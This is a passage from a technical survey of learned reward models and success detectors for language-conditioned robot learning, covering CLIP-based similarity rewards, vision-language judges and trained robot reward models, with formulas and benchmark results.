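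The second task used 36 instructions for abstract arrangements, such as a "snake" or a "circle" of blocks, with about 390 million correct final states. The team supplied 100,000 examples and deliberately wrote no reward function. From ten training runs, they picked the policy that scored best on its learned reward. Because a policy that exploited its reward model would also have scored well, they then judged 200 episodes by hand. The chosen policy built the right shape in 58% of episodes, including 92% of those with four blocks and 24% of those with eight. With eight blocks, the agent tended towards the right shape, but the four blocks of the other colour got in its way. This suggests that the policy was a bigger problem than the reward model.

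### Separating what to do from how to do it

Bahdanau and colleagues then made all red squares immovable. Most instructions involving a red square were still possible, since the agent could bring the other block to it, but success on them fell from 98% to 52%. The team then froze the reward model and trained the policy further against it, without any new examples. Success rose to 69.3%, recovering a little over a third of the drop.

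The reward model remained useful because a finished arrangement looks the same whichever block moved. It had learned which arrangements satisfy the instruction, and only the policy's knowledge of how to produce them was out of date. This is an advantage of learning a reward, but the test changed only how objects move. New lighting or an unfamiliar type of block would change the images and so test the reward model.

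In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) tested how well a learned reward carries over to new houses. Their method, language-conditioned inverse reinforcement learning, infers one reward function for many commands from demonstrations paired with those commands.

The experiments used 1,413 tasks in simulated houses, with ten demonstrations for each training task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. GAIL-Exact is a related method that trains a discriminator on demonstrations.

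| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL-Exact | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| Language-conditioned inverse reinforcement learning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward model trained on the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

The learned reward carried over to new houses much better than copied actions did. However, the comparison with AGILE is uneven because AGILE had to train its policy by trial and error, while inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL-Exact used a complete model of each training house to compute the best policy exactly. When Fu and colleagues gave their learned reward to a trial-and-error learner, success in new houses fell from 36.4% to 8.0%. The reward model trained on the true reward reached only 9.2% in the same test, so most of the difficulty was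 in finding the goal.

AGILE and this method both used commands built from templates. Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, used navigation instructions written by people, averaging 29 words, but still needed demonstrations. They point out that hindsight experience replay, which reuses a failed attempt by replacing the goal with the state the agent reached, doesn't work directly when the goal is a sentence. They therefore trained a model to write an instruction that fits what the agent did.

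### Describing recordings afterwards

People can also write these sentences. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) used 3,000 recordings of a robot arm at a desk with drawers. The recordings came from policies that were still learning other behaviours and often completed no task. Crowd workers watched the recordings and wrote 6,000 commands describing what the robot had done, such as "pull the drawer out". Nobody had to demonstrate a task or arrange a finished state.

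The LOReL method trains a classifier that receives the first image, a later image and a sentence, and predicts whether the change between the images fulfils the sentence. The classifier needs the first image because a single photograph of a stapler doesn't show whether the stapler has moved. The negative examples are image pairs from recordings with a different description, and pairs in reverse order. For "open the left drawer", a reversed pair shows the drawer closing.

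The robot uses a second model, trained on the same recordings, to predict the image that each of many possible action sequences would lead to. It then carries out the sequence the classifier scores highest. On five tasks with ten trials each, it succeeded 66% of the time. Without the reversed pairs, this fell to 36%. Success at opening the left drawer dropped from 90% to 30%, while the two tasks that only involved reaching for something were unaffected.

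LOReL also benefited from a language model already trained on ordinary text. In simulation, it succeeded 56% of the time with the original commands and 46% when volunteers reworded them, for example from "turn faucet left" to "spin nozzle left". When the team trained the language part from scratch, the success rates were 40% and 21%.

Because the classifier compares only two images, it can't learn instructions such as "close the drawer slowly". The annotators' descriptions can also leave out part of what happened. If a recording shows the arm putting the mug on the shelf and breaking a glass, but the annotator writes only "put the mug on the shelf", the classifier learns to count that outcome as a success.

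### How pretrained models changed the need for pairs

AGILE had to learn the meaning of every word from its examples, whereas a pretrained vision-language model can already recognize mugs and shelves. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) tested how much this helps by asking one such model, Flamingo, whether an agent had completed its task. Without further training, Flamingo's accuracy was close to chance. They then trained it on about 547,000 labelled trajectories from a simulated household and compared it with a detector built specifically for that household.

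The purpose-built detector and Flamingo were about equally accurate on familiar tasks. On tasks with new objects, actions or descriptions, the detector scored 49.9%, where guessing gives 50%, and Flamingo scored 59.3%. AGILE's success on held-out instructions is therefore weak evidence that it would handle unfamiliar words. In 2023, pretraining helped with such words, but developers still needed large amounts of paired data.

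That is no longer true for many tasks. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested how well general models could tell success from failure in 268 recorded attempts by a low-cost robot arm. GPT-6 Astra, without any training on these recordings, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 93.3%. Chen also trained a smaller open model on 52,598 labelled episodes, including some from the same type of arm. Its balanced accuracy rose from 88.1% to 95.2% on the 268 attempts, but did not improve on 459 attempts from labs and robots outside the training data, where it was 79.4% before training and 78.2% after.

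Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) found similar results with *FailBench*, a broader test of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The five detectors that other teams had trained to recognise robot failures all did worse than the general models they were built from. Training on pairs from one setting can evidently damage a model's judgment in others.

### When paired data is still worth collecting

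Collecting pairs is most worthwhile for a robot that will do similar work in the same place for a long time. In Chen's test, the average error rate on the familiar arm fell from 11.9% to 4.8%. It makes sense to start from a model already trained on robot data. When Liang and colleagues adapted their general robot reward model to a new set of failure videos, it tracked progress better than models that started from a general vision-language model.

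Even a developer who uses a pretrained model unchanged needs some labelled attempts to choose the minimum score that counts as success. The probabilities from Chen's model were off by an average of about 3 percentage points on the familiar arm, but about 15 on unfamiliar robots. A hundred labelled failures from the actual workspace are enough to estimate a false-positive rate of 5% to within about 4 percentage points.

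Pairs can also teach a meaning specific to one setting. In AGILE's grid world, the designers arbitrarily defined "above" as immediately above, and the model learned this from examples. If users can put such a rule into words, adding it to the prompt takes less work. If they can't, one picture of the finished task may be enough. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, asked a pretrained model whether a robot had closed a tap. The model was right 42% of the time without such a picture and 100% of the time with one. This was a single simulated task, but adding a picture is quick to try before collecting thousands of pairs.

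If many people will give the robot instructions, each outcome should be paired with several wordings of the instruction. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* that rewording an instruction could change a general model's rating of the same attempt from failure to success. Reward models trained on robot trajectories were much more stable.

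More pairs may not help when the video doesn't show what decides the outcome. On assembly tasks where success depended on whether parts had made contact, none of the 13 models that Navasardyan and colleagues tested exceeded a balanced accuracy of 60%. For detecting a peg that stops just short of its hole, a closer camera or a force sensor is likely to help more than another thousand labelled videos.

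## Scoring behaviour against a sentence with pretrained models

A user who can't supply thousands of labelled outcomes can use a model pretrained on captioned pictures from the internet. It can score a camera image against a sentence like "a mug on a shelf" without any examples of the task (*zero-shot* use). Early methods measured how similar the image was to the sentence. Most later ones ask a general-purpose model a question about what the robot did.

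### Similarity as a reward

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. One network turns images into vectors, and the other turns sentences into vectors of the same length. Each training batch contained 32,768 real pairs, and matching each image with the other images' texts gave roughly one billion wrong pairs. Training taught the networks to produce vectors that point in similar directions for real pairs and in different directions for wrong ones. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors' directions match, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

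To turn this into a reward, let I(s) be the vector for the image of state s and L(c) the vector for the instruction c. Then

R(s) = I(s) · L(c) / ( ‖I(s)‖ ‖L(c)‖ ).

Real CLIP vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the sentence "a mug on a shelf" has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an image of the mug held just below the shelf has (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both have length 1, so the reward is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. An image of the mug on the shelf at dusk has the vector (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), where the third number comes from the poor light. Its reward is only 0.80, lower than that of the first image, even though it shows the task completed.

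Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, first tried a reward of this kind. It was enough to train a simulated double pendulum to balance, but it failed for pushing, stacking and placing objects. When the goal was for a yellow object to be close to a blue one, the score rose as the objects got closer, then dropped in the image where they were closest.

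CLIP could still locate each object, so the team used those locations to produce better captions. A program found the part of the image that most affected CLIP's response to a phrase such as "red block". Handwritten rules then turned the objects' coordinates into sentences. For example, one object was "on top of" another if the two were roughly aligned and the first was slightly higher. The team trained a new CLIP-style model on these captions and gave a reward of 1 when an image matched the goal sentence better than any negative sentence.

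On three simulated tasks, this reward worked as well as the simulator's own success signal. But the user had to name the objects in advance, and an engineer had to define every spatial relation. The method is therefore close to writing a logical formula and using CLIP to help detect whether its propositions are true.

### VLM-RM and the humanoid poses

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) went back to plain similarity but used larger versions of CLIP. They used this method, VLM-RM, to train a simulated humanoid to take eight poses, each described in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

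The user can add a *baseline* sentence that describes the scene without the task, here "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the vectors for the goal sentence, the baseline and the current image, each scaled to length 1. The reward becomes

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖ α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g ‖²,

where proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through b and g. With α = 0, this is ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1, only the position along the line from baseline to goal counts, and everything else about the image drops out. In the mug example, let the baseline be "a mug", with the vector (1, 0, 0). With α = 1, the image of the mug on the shelf at dusk scores 0.996 and the image of the mug below the shelf scores 0.964, so the order is now right.

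The projection brought the kneeling reward closer to human labels, mainly with smaller CLIP models. It did not make the failed poses succeed, and the main results were obtained without it.

No true reward existed for these poses, so one author watched 100 attempts at each and estimated how much of the time the humanoid held the pose. An attempt counted as a success if the share was at least half. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for crossed arms and for standing on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that this method may be biased, and published videos of the results.

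The method also worked better when the scene looked realistic. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the humanoid knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and also improving the camera position raised it to 100%.

Model size had an even larger effect. The humanoid learned to kneel with a success rate of 100% when the reward came from the largest of four CLIP models, and 0% with each of the other three. Yet the reward's agreement with human labels improved steadily with size, so it is hard to tell from that agreement alone whether a reward is good enough to train a policy.

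Newer methods now use VLM-RM as a baseline. *MVR* (2026), which rewards agents using video from several cameras, compares itself with VLM-RM and notes that VLM-RM's original tasks were static poses. The comparison probably understates what VLM-RM could do, because it uses the second-largest of those four CLIP models, which had failed to teach kneeling.

### Why similarity is a noisy reward

A static pose suits this kind of reward because one picture can show success. In most robot tasks, consecutive images are nearly identical, and CLIP's training did little to teach it to distinguish them because it mostly contrasted unrelated pictures. Suppose the similarity between image and sentence rises from 0.22 to 0.30 over 100 steps, or 0.0008 per step. A passing shadow that changes the similarity by 0.01 then has as much effect as about 12 steps of progress.

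*Preference VLM* (2025) plotted the similarity reward during an expert's attempt at a manipulation task and found that it only partly followed the expert's progress. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained policies on CLIP similarity for seven simulated tasks. The policies solved only one of them, balancing a pole on a cart.

Similarity scores also capture word order and negation poorly. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained similarity models on expert recordings from three games, then altered the pairs of recordings and instructions. The alterations were putting "do not" in front of the instruction, reversing the recording, swapping the order of two subtasks or cutting one off. The altered pairs still got high scores, although the behaviour no longer fulfilled the instruction.

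The team then measured the damage to learning. Their agents followed a written walkthrough and received a similarity reward for each instruction, on top of the game's own sparse reward. The table shows the results for a model that scores the current frame. Higher scores are better, and the correction is explained below.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
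| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Bonus for exploring | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity with correction | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Corrected similarity and exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, agents did worse with the uncorrected similarity reward than with no added reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, they even received the similarity reward for falling off cliffs.

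Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than missed successes. To test this, they started from a perfect reward and either removed it from some of the subgoals or added small false rewards in some parts of the map. The false rewards did more harm. The comparison isn't quite even, because a given percentage of the map covers many more places than the same percentage of subgoals. But real tasks also have many more ways to fail than to succeed.

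Their correction, BiMI, gives a reward only once per instruction, when the similarity passes a threshold. The reward is 1 − f, where f is the share of steps on which the previous policy was above that threshold. An instruction that seemed fulfilled on 40% of those steps therefore gives a reward of only 0.6. They set the threshold so that, say, 90% of known successes pass, but this doesn't limit how many failures also pass.

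The correction tripled the Minigrid score. In Montezuma's Revenge, combining it with the exploration bonus worked much better than using either alone. In Crafter, however, every version with a similarity reward scored lower than the version with no added reward.

### Asking whether the task is done

A *judge* is a general-purpose model that an engineer prompts to score or compare behaviour. Unlike CLIP, it can process an instruction and several images together.

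The simplest prompt is a yes-or-no question. Du and colleagues tested the Flamingo model as a success detector by cutting recordings into clips of about seven seconds and keeping eight frames from each. They asked one question per clip, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" In the simulated household, an attempt counted as a success if the answer was yes for any clip. Under this rule, a longer attempt is more likely to be counted as a success because of a false alarm, as it is with the *shelf* detector.

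Without further training, Flamingo's accuracy was near chance, and putting four examples in the prompt did little to improve it. On videos of people doing everyday tasks, accuracy rose only from 50% to 52%. Even at 3 billion parameters, the model took so much computation to run that Du and colleagues considered it difficult to use while a robot was acting. They used a fine-tuned version to select recordings for a policy to imitate, but did not use it to train a policy by trial and error.

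Larger general models were still unreliable a year later. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro whole videos of six simulated two-armed tasks and asked whether the robot had succeeded. Only 33% of the attempts it accepted had succeeded, or 44% when it wrote out its reasoning first, so a policy trained to imitate the accepted attempts would mostly have copied failures.

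By 2026, pretrained models could judge many tasks without further training. GPT-6 Astra, for example, judged Chen's robot-arm recordings accurately without any training on them. Such a judge needs only one question per attempt, but its reward is sparse. TOPReward gets a graded score by asking the model whether the task is complete and using the probability it assigns to the word "true". Zhang and colleagues warn that scores from models without further training are not calibrated measures of progress, and often need rescaling, a threshold or a comparison with the previous step before they can serve as a reward.

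### Asking which of two images is better

Wang and colleagues tried having a judge score single images from 0 to 1. When the task was opening a drawer, most of the scores were 0, and the reward model trained on them gave 0 at every step. In their main method, RL-VLM-F, the judge compares two images instead.

1. The policy acts, and the system stores the camera images.
2. At intervals, the system picks random pairs of stored images and asks the judge to describe both and compare them with respect to the goal.
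3. In a second query, the judge turns its own description into a label: the first image is better, the second is better, or there is no clear difference. The system discards pairs with no clear difference.
4. A small network r learns to give the preferred images higher rewards. The system then recomputes the rewards for all stored experience, and the policy continues training.

Step 4 uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which converts two rewards into the probability that image s₁ is better than image s₀:

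P(s₁ better than s₀) = exp r(s₁) / ( exp r(s₀) + exp r(s₁) ).

The loss for each pair is −log of the probability that the network gives to the judge's choice. If r(s₁) = 1.2 and r(s₀) = 0.2, the network gives s₁ a probability of 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the judge chose s₁ and 1.31 if it chose s₀, so a label to which the network gave a low probability changes the network more.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would not change it. The network therefore learns which states are better but not which state counts as finished. If attempts can end early, the arbitrary constant added to each reward can also make long attempts look better or worse than short ones.

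For the three tasks with a robot arm, the system queried the model on 40 pairs every 4,000 steps, up to 20,000 pairs. With two queries per pair, that is at most 40,000 queries over 2 million steps. If each query took a second, they would take about 11 hours, compared with 23 days for one query at every step. For cloth folding, a usage limit on GPT-4V capped the total at 500 pairs.

RL-VLM-F did better than CLIP similarity and direct scoring on all seven tasks. On all but cloth folding, it matched or exceeded the same method trained with correct labels from the simulator. The judge, Gemini Pro on most tasks, was right more often than wrong, and its accuracy rose when the two images differed more in progress. The network can average out some of the errors on similar images because it learns from thousands of pairs.

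The set-up made the tasks easier by hiding the robot arm from the judge, starting the gripper close to the object, and giving the policy exact positions instead of images. Comparing single images also can't show how the robot reached a state. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same labelling to a fixed set of recordings. This avoids querying the judge during training, but the reward model is never trained on the new behaviour that its reward encourages.

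### Asking for progress on shuffled frames

Ma and colleagues developed generative value learning (GVL) to score every stage of an attempt. They give a judge 30 frames from a video and ask what percentage of the task is complete in each, so one query per attempt produces 30 scores.

When the frames were in order, Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to give steadily rising percentages whatever the robot did. GVL therefore shuffles them, so that the model has to judge each frame by its content. It also shows the model the video's first frame and identifies it as the start. Without this, the model often couldn't tell a video from its reverse, since a drawer can open or close. GVL gives the model all the frames together because, on one robot dataset, scoring them one at a time produced an almost random order.

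To test GVL on more than 300 tasks without human labels, Ma and colleagues introduced *value-order correlation*. It is the rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true order of the frames in a successful recording:

VOC = rank-correlation( (v₁, …, v_T), (1, …, T) ),

where v_t is the percentage for frame t after the program has put the frames back in order. A VOC of 1 means that the predictions always rise, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that they always fall. If the predictions for five frames are 0, 30, 20, 60 and 100, one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order and the VOC is 0.9.

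On the dataset where single frames had scored −0.08, GVL scored 0.74. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, its median score was only 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one solved example of the same task, but that example is a demonstration. Videos of people doing the task also helped.

GVL can also detect success, because the frames of a failed attempt are harder to put back in order. Accepting only attempts with a VOC above 0.5 gave a precision of 71%, compared with 33% when the same model was asked the yes-or-no question.

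On seven real tasks, Ma and colleagues used the scores to give more weight to recorded actions that were followed by progress. The resulting policies did better than ordinary imitation on four tasks, equally well on one and worse on two. Those two were among the tasks with the lowest VOC, where the overhead camera didn't show progress clearly. With ten trials per task, these differences are only suggestive.

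*OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models, using 15 frames per video. The table shows the average VOC on four robot datasets, with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | NYU Door | Berkeley MVP | CMU Stretch | NYU Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
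| Qwen2.5-VL (32B) | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The models did well at opening doors, but the open models were close to random on some of the other tasks. The team also tested the models on electronic assembly that required sub-millimetre precision, using videos kept private so that no model could have trained on them. The models scored at or below chance without examples, and most scored between 0.1 and 0.3 when given two. All of these models now have stronger successors, so the figures are a lower limit on what a current judge could do.

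Even a perfect VOC would be weak evidence that a judge recognises success. If the robot put the mug on the shelf and then knocked it off, an accurate progress score would fall at the end, while a score that only rose with time would keep climbing. VOC uses recordings of successful attempts, where the two scores look the same. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. In their test of 27 evaluators, including some trained on robot data, step-by-step scores followed the course of an attempt more closely than the actual state of the task.

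## Training general reward models for robots

General-purpose judges can already score many robot tasks, but they often fail to detect when a robot loses progress, and querying the strongest ones on every attempt is expensive. Several teams have therefore trained dedicated reward models, aiming for a single model that takes a video of any robot and any instruction and returns a score.

The main obstacle is that robot datasets contain mostly successes. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection used to train several of these models, has about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Researchers recorded them for policies to imitate, so they had little reason to keep failures. If every training video shows a success, a model can fit the data perfectly by giving every video the highest score.

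One way around this is to score single frames by time. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) took eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording and labelled them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The resulting progress score improved on plain imitation in simulation and on four real tasks. But later frames always get higher labels, so nothing in the training data shows an attempt going wrong.

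### Turning successes into failures

Other teams create examples of failure by editing recordings of successful attempts. Suppose a video of a robot putting a mug on a shelf is paired with the instruction "put the mug on the shelf." An engineer can turn this pair into an example of failure in three ways.

An engineer can turn a video of a success into an example of partial success or failure by changing the instruction. Lee and colleagues automated this for their reward model, RoboReward. A vision-language model describes the video, a language model proposes instructions that the video would fulfil only partly or not at all, and a final check discards labels that don't fit. For a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" counts as partial success and "clean the pot on the stove" as failure. This is the reverse of hindsight relabelling, which turns failures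 into successes. It trains the model to judge the video against the instruction instead of rewarding any competent movement. But the robot in the video is always doing something well, so the method provides no examples of fumbled grasps or broken glasses.

Lee and colleagues also cut videos short at an early, middle or late point without changing the instruction. From these clips, the model learns that carrying the mug towards the shelf earns less reward than putting it there. Real failures often look different, though. A failed attempt might end with the mug on the floor, not in the gripper as in a shortened video.

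Playing part of a video backwards teaches the model that progress can be lost, much like the reversed image pairs in LOReL. Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues) plays a recording forwards to some point and then part of the way back, and trains the progress score to fall during the reversed part. However, reversed video can look different from a real failure. If the recording shows a gripper placing a mug on a shelf, the reversed part shows the gripper lifting it off again, whereas a mug that is really dropped slips, falls and perhaps rolls away.

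Lee and colleagues measured how much the edited videos help. They scored attempts from 1 to 5 and calculated the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on all the data had an error of 0.845 on their benchmark. The error rose to 1.075 without the shortened videos and to 1.450 without either kind of edited failure.

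This probably overstates the benefit for real failures. Most of the benchmark comes from Open X-Embodiment, where every original recording is a success, so the failures in that part are also edited. The only real failures come from RoboArena, where people score policies on real robots. On that part, the model did slightly better without the edited failures (0.797 against 0.806). It had also trained on other RoboArena attempts, all from one type of robot, so the test can't show whether edited failures help with real failures on other robots.

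### RoboReward's five-level scores

RoboReward gives one score to a finished attempt:

- 1: nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
- 2: there is a small but insufficient change.
- 3: there is good progress, but the result violates a major requirement or several requirements.
- 4: the result misses one minor requirement.
- 5: the result meets every requirement.

Lee and colleagues chose graded progress because it trained policies better in their simulations than a learned success-or-failure score did. They preferred five grades to a continuous scale because people can apply them more consistently.

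They then tested whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy. They saved copies of a reward model at different stages of training, measured each copy's accuracy on held-out attempts, and used each one to train policies on three simulated tasks. The correlation between accuracy and policy success was 0.83. That is encouraging, but the copies came from one model and differed mainly in how long they had trained. Two unrelated models with the same average error could make very different mistakes, and a policy might exploit one model's mistakes more easily than the other's.

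The RoboRewardBench benchmark has 2,831 attempts by 14 kinds of robot, and a person checked every label. Among 22 models, the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward had the lowest error, 0.665. GPT-5 mini followed with 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, had 0.906. The overall error is an average over the data sources, so the 1,000 RoboArena attempts account for only about 5% of it. On those attempts alone, RoboReward's error was 0.768 and GPT-5 mini's was 0.862. But RoboReward's error was 1.394 on a two-armed robot handling a towel.

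The more important test was on a real robot arm. Lee and colleagues started with a policy learned from demonstrations of other tasks, then trained it for 6,000 steps with each of three reward sources. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
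| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person marking successes | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was not trained on either task, so a reward model can be useful on tasks outside its training data. The remaining gap between RoboReward and human judgment is small on the drawer task but substantial on the monkey task.

### How Robometer learns from unlabelled failures

Failed attempts are hard to label with progress. If a robot lifts the mug, drops it and lifts it again, someone would have to decide how much progress each moment represents. It is much easier to say that this attempt was worse than a successful one. Robometer therefore learns from comparisons as well as from progress labels, and trains on the sum of three losses:

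L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success.

The progress loss applies to frames with a known label. In a demonstration lasting T frames, frame t has the target t/T. The model predicts a probability for each of ten bins between 0 and 1, and the loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the target. Targets decrease over reversed segments, and every frame has a target of 0 when a video is paired with the wrong instruction.

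For the preference loss, the model receives two videos and one instruction, and outputs a number z. The loss is

−log σ(z) if the first video is better, and −log(1 − σ(z)) if the second is better,

where σ is the same function as in contrastive learning and σ(z) is the predicted probability that the first is better. A failed attempt can be one of the two videos without any progress label of its own. Both videos always have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

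The success loss trains the model to output 1 at the last frame of a demonstration and 0 before it. People often keep recording after the task is done, so the team inspected ten recordings from each source to find when the task ended.

Besides robot recordings, the training set includes human videos and simulations. The team tested Robometer on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well its final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the failed, partly successful and successful attempts score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, two pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so τ is 1/3.

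Robometer reached 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data instead of its own, so more of the advantage came from the data than from the training method.

Robometer's rewards also improved policies. A general robot policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts at a one-stage task reached 85% after at most 45 minutes of training with Robometer, and 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, its success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The comparison puts RoboReward at a disadvantage, since Lee and colleagues designed it to score finished attempts, not to decide when to stop one.

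Robometer also used its reward model to choose clips from unlabelled recordings for a policy to imitate. Across two tasks, the resulting policies succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as policies trained on clips chosen by the best alternative method.

### Flora-Rewarder and labels for every half-second

*FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) presents Flora-Rewarder, a 27-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. Depending on the prompt, it can score a whole attempt from 1 to 5, apply a rubric the user writes for the task, or label each half-second as normal, suboptimal or a failure. Its training data includes such half-second labels from people who watched the recordings.

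To score a whole attempt, the model assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 5, and a program converts the probability-weighted average score into a reward from 0 to 1. If the model gives 60% to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the average is 4.4 and the reward is (4.4 − 1)/4 = 0.85. The average can distinguish attempts that would receive the same whole-number score.

Flora-Rewarder's error on RoboRewardBench was 0.40, compared with 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.665 for RoboReward. Its advantage over GPT-6 Astra came from scoring partly completed tasks more accurately. GPT-6 Astra was better at ranking Robometer's test recordings (τ of 0.82 versus 0.72) and at applying rubrics, so training on robot data doesn't guarantee that a reward model will outperform the strongest general models.

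The half-second labels are a harder test. On 40 recordings of two-armed robots, Flora-Rewarder found 53.3% of the failure steps. GPT-6 Astra found none, and no other general model found more than 11.7%. But Flora-Rewarder also marked about 11% of normal steps as failures. At these rates, in a one-minute attempt with 4 failures among 120 steps, it would find about 2 of the failures and raise about 13 false alarms. It also uses later frames to judge each step, so it is suited to labelling finished recordings and can't warn a robot during an attempt.

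### Agreement with human rankings

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared human evaluators with three other reward models: ReWiND, which learns from successful and edited recordings; GPT-5 with the shuffled-frame prompt from generative value learning; and Robo-Dopamine, which compares images from before and after a movement. In RoboArena, a person watches several policies attempt the same task and scores each attempt from 0 to 100. The paper measured how often each reward model ranked two attempts in the same order as the person, where guessing would give 0.5.

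Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.77 for picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 0.6s for reorienting objects and pouring, and only 0.52 to 0.62 for tool-use tasks such as wiping a whiteboard.

One of their own recordings closely resembles the problem of the mug and the glasses. The robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models kept giving high scores because the lid was still moving towards the table.

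These figures may exaggerate the problem. Tian and colleagues summed the scores from all steps, which could favour long attempts, and they didn't test RoboReward, Robometer or Flora-Rewarder. Still, the pattern is plausible, because it is much easier to see whether an object has moved than to judge how well a robot used a tool.

### What RRM-Bench-1K found

The most detailed independent test so far is RRM-Bench-1K, from a separate team, Liang, Lin and colleagues. It has 1,117 videos of robots running learned policies on 52 tasks, so every failure happened naturally. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or lost. The benchmark has four *contrast suites*, which pair attempts that look similar but deserve different judgments:

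- Action and effect: a robot wipes a table with a cloth, or makes the same movement with an empty gripper.
- Constraints: a robot places the right object in the right basket, or does an equally neat job with the wrong object or basket.
- Persistence: books stay on the shelf, or the robot later knocks the shelf over.
- Visibility: one camera shows the result, and another camera filming the same attempt doesn't.

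The best of the 27 evaluators were good at judging finished attempts. Among several attempts at the same task, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete one in 85% of cases and Flora-Rewarder did so in 75%, compared with 44% for a random choice. The team also ranked all attempts by final score and kept the top tenth. All of the attempts kept using Robometer's scores were full successes, as were 93% of those kept using RoboReward's, compared with the 47% expected from a random selection.

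The first two suites include only 34 failed attempts. Flora-Rewarder gave 3% of them (one video) a final score typical of a success, compared with 9% for Robometer and 56% for TOPReward.

The evaluators did much worse at following an attempt as it happened. The team looked at every one-second interval in which the true state of the task improved or worsened. It worsened in about 10% of them. The clock in the table is a control that ignores the video and reports only elapsed time. Value-order correlation (VOC) measures how closely scores follow the order of frames in successful attempts.

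| Evaluator | Falls detected | Reported falls that were real | VOC | Ranking of final scores (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward (4B) | 4% | 21% | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 47% | 17% | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 24% | 74% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Clock | 0% | none reported | 1.00 | 0.00 |

RoboReward missed nearly all falls, partly because its five-grade scale is too coarse to register small changes. Flora-Rewarder found almost half, but most of its reports were false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol missed three quarters of falls but was usually right when it reported one. Given only two neighbouring frames at a time, it detected 36% of falls, but only 33% of its reports were correct.

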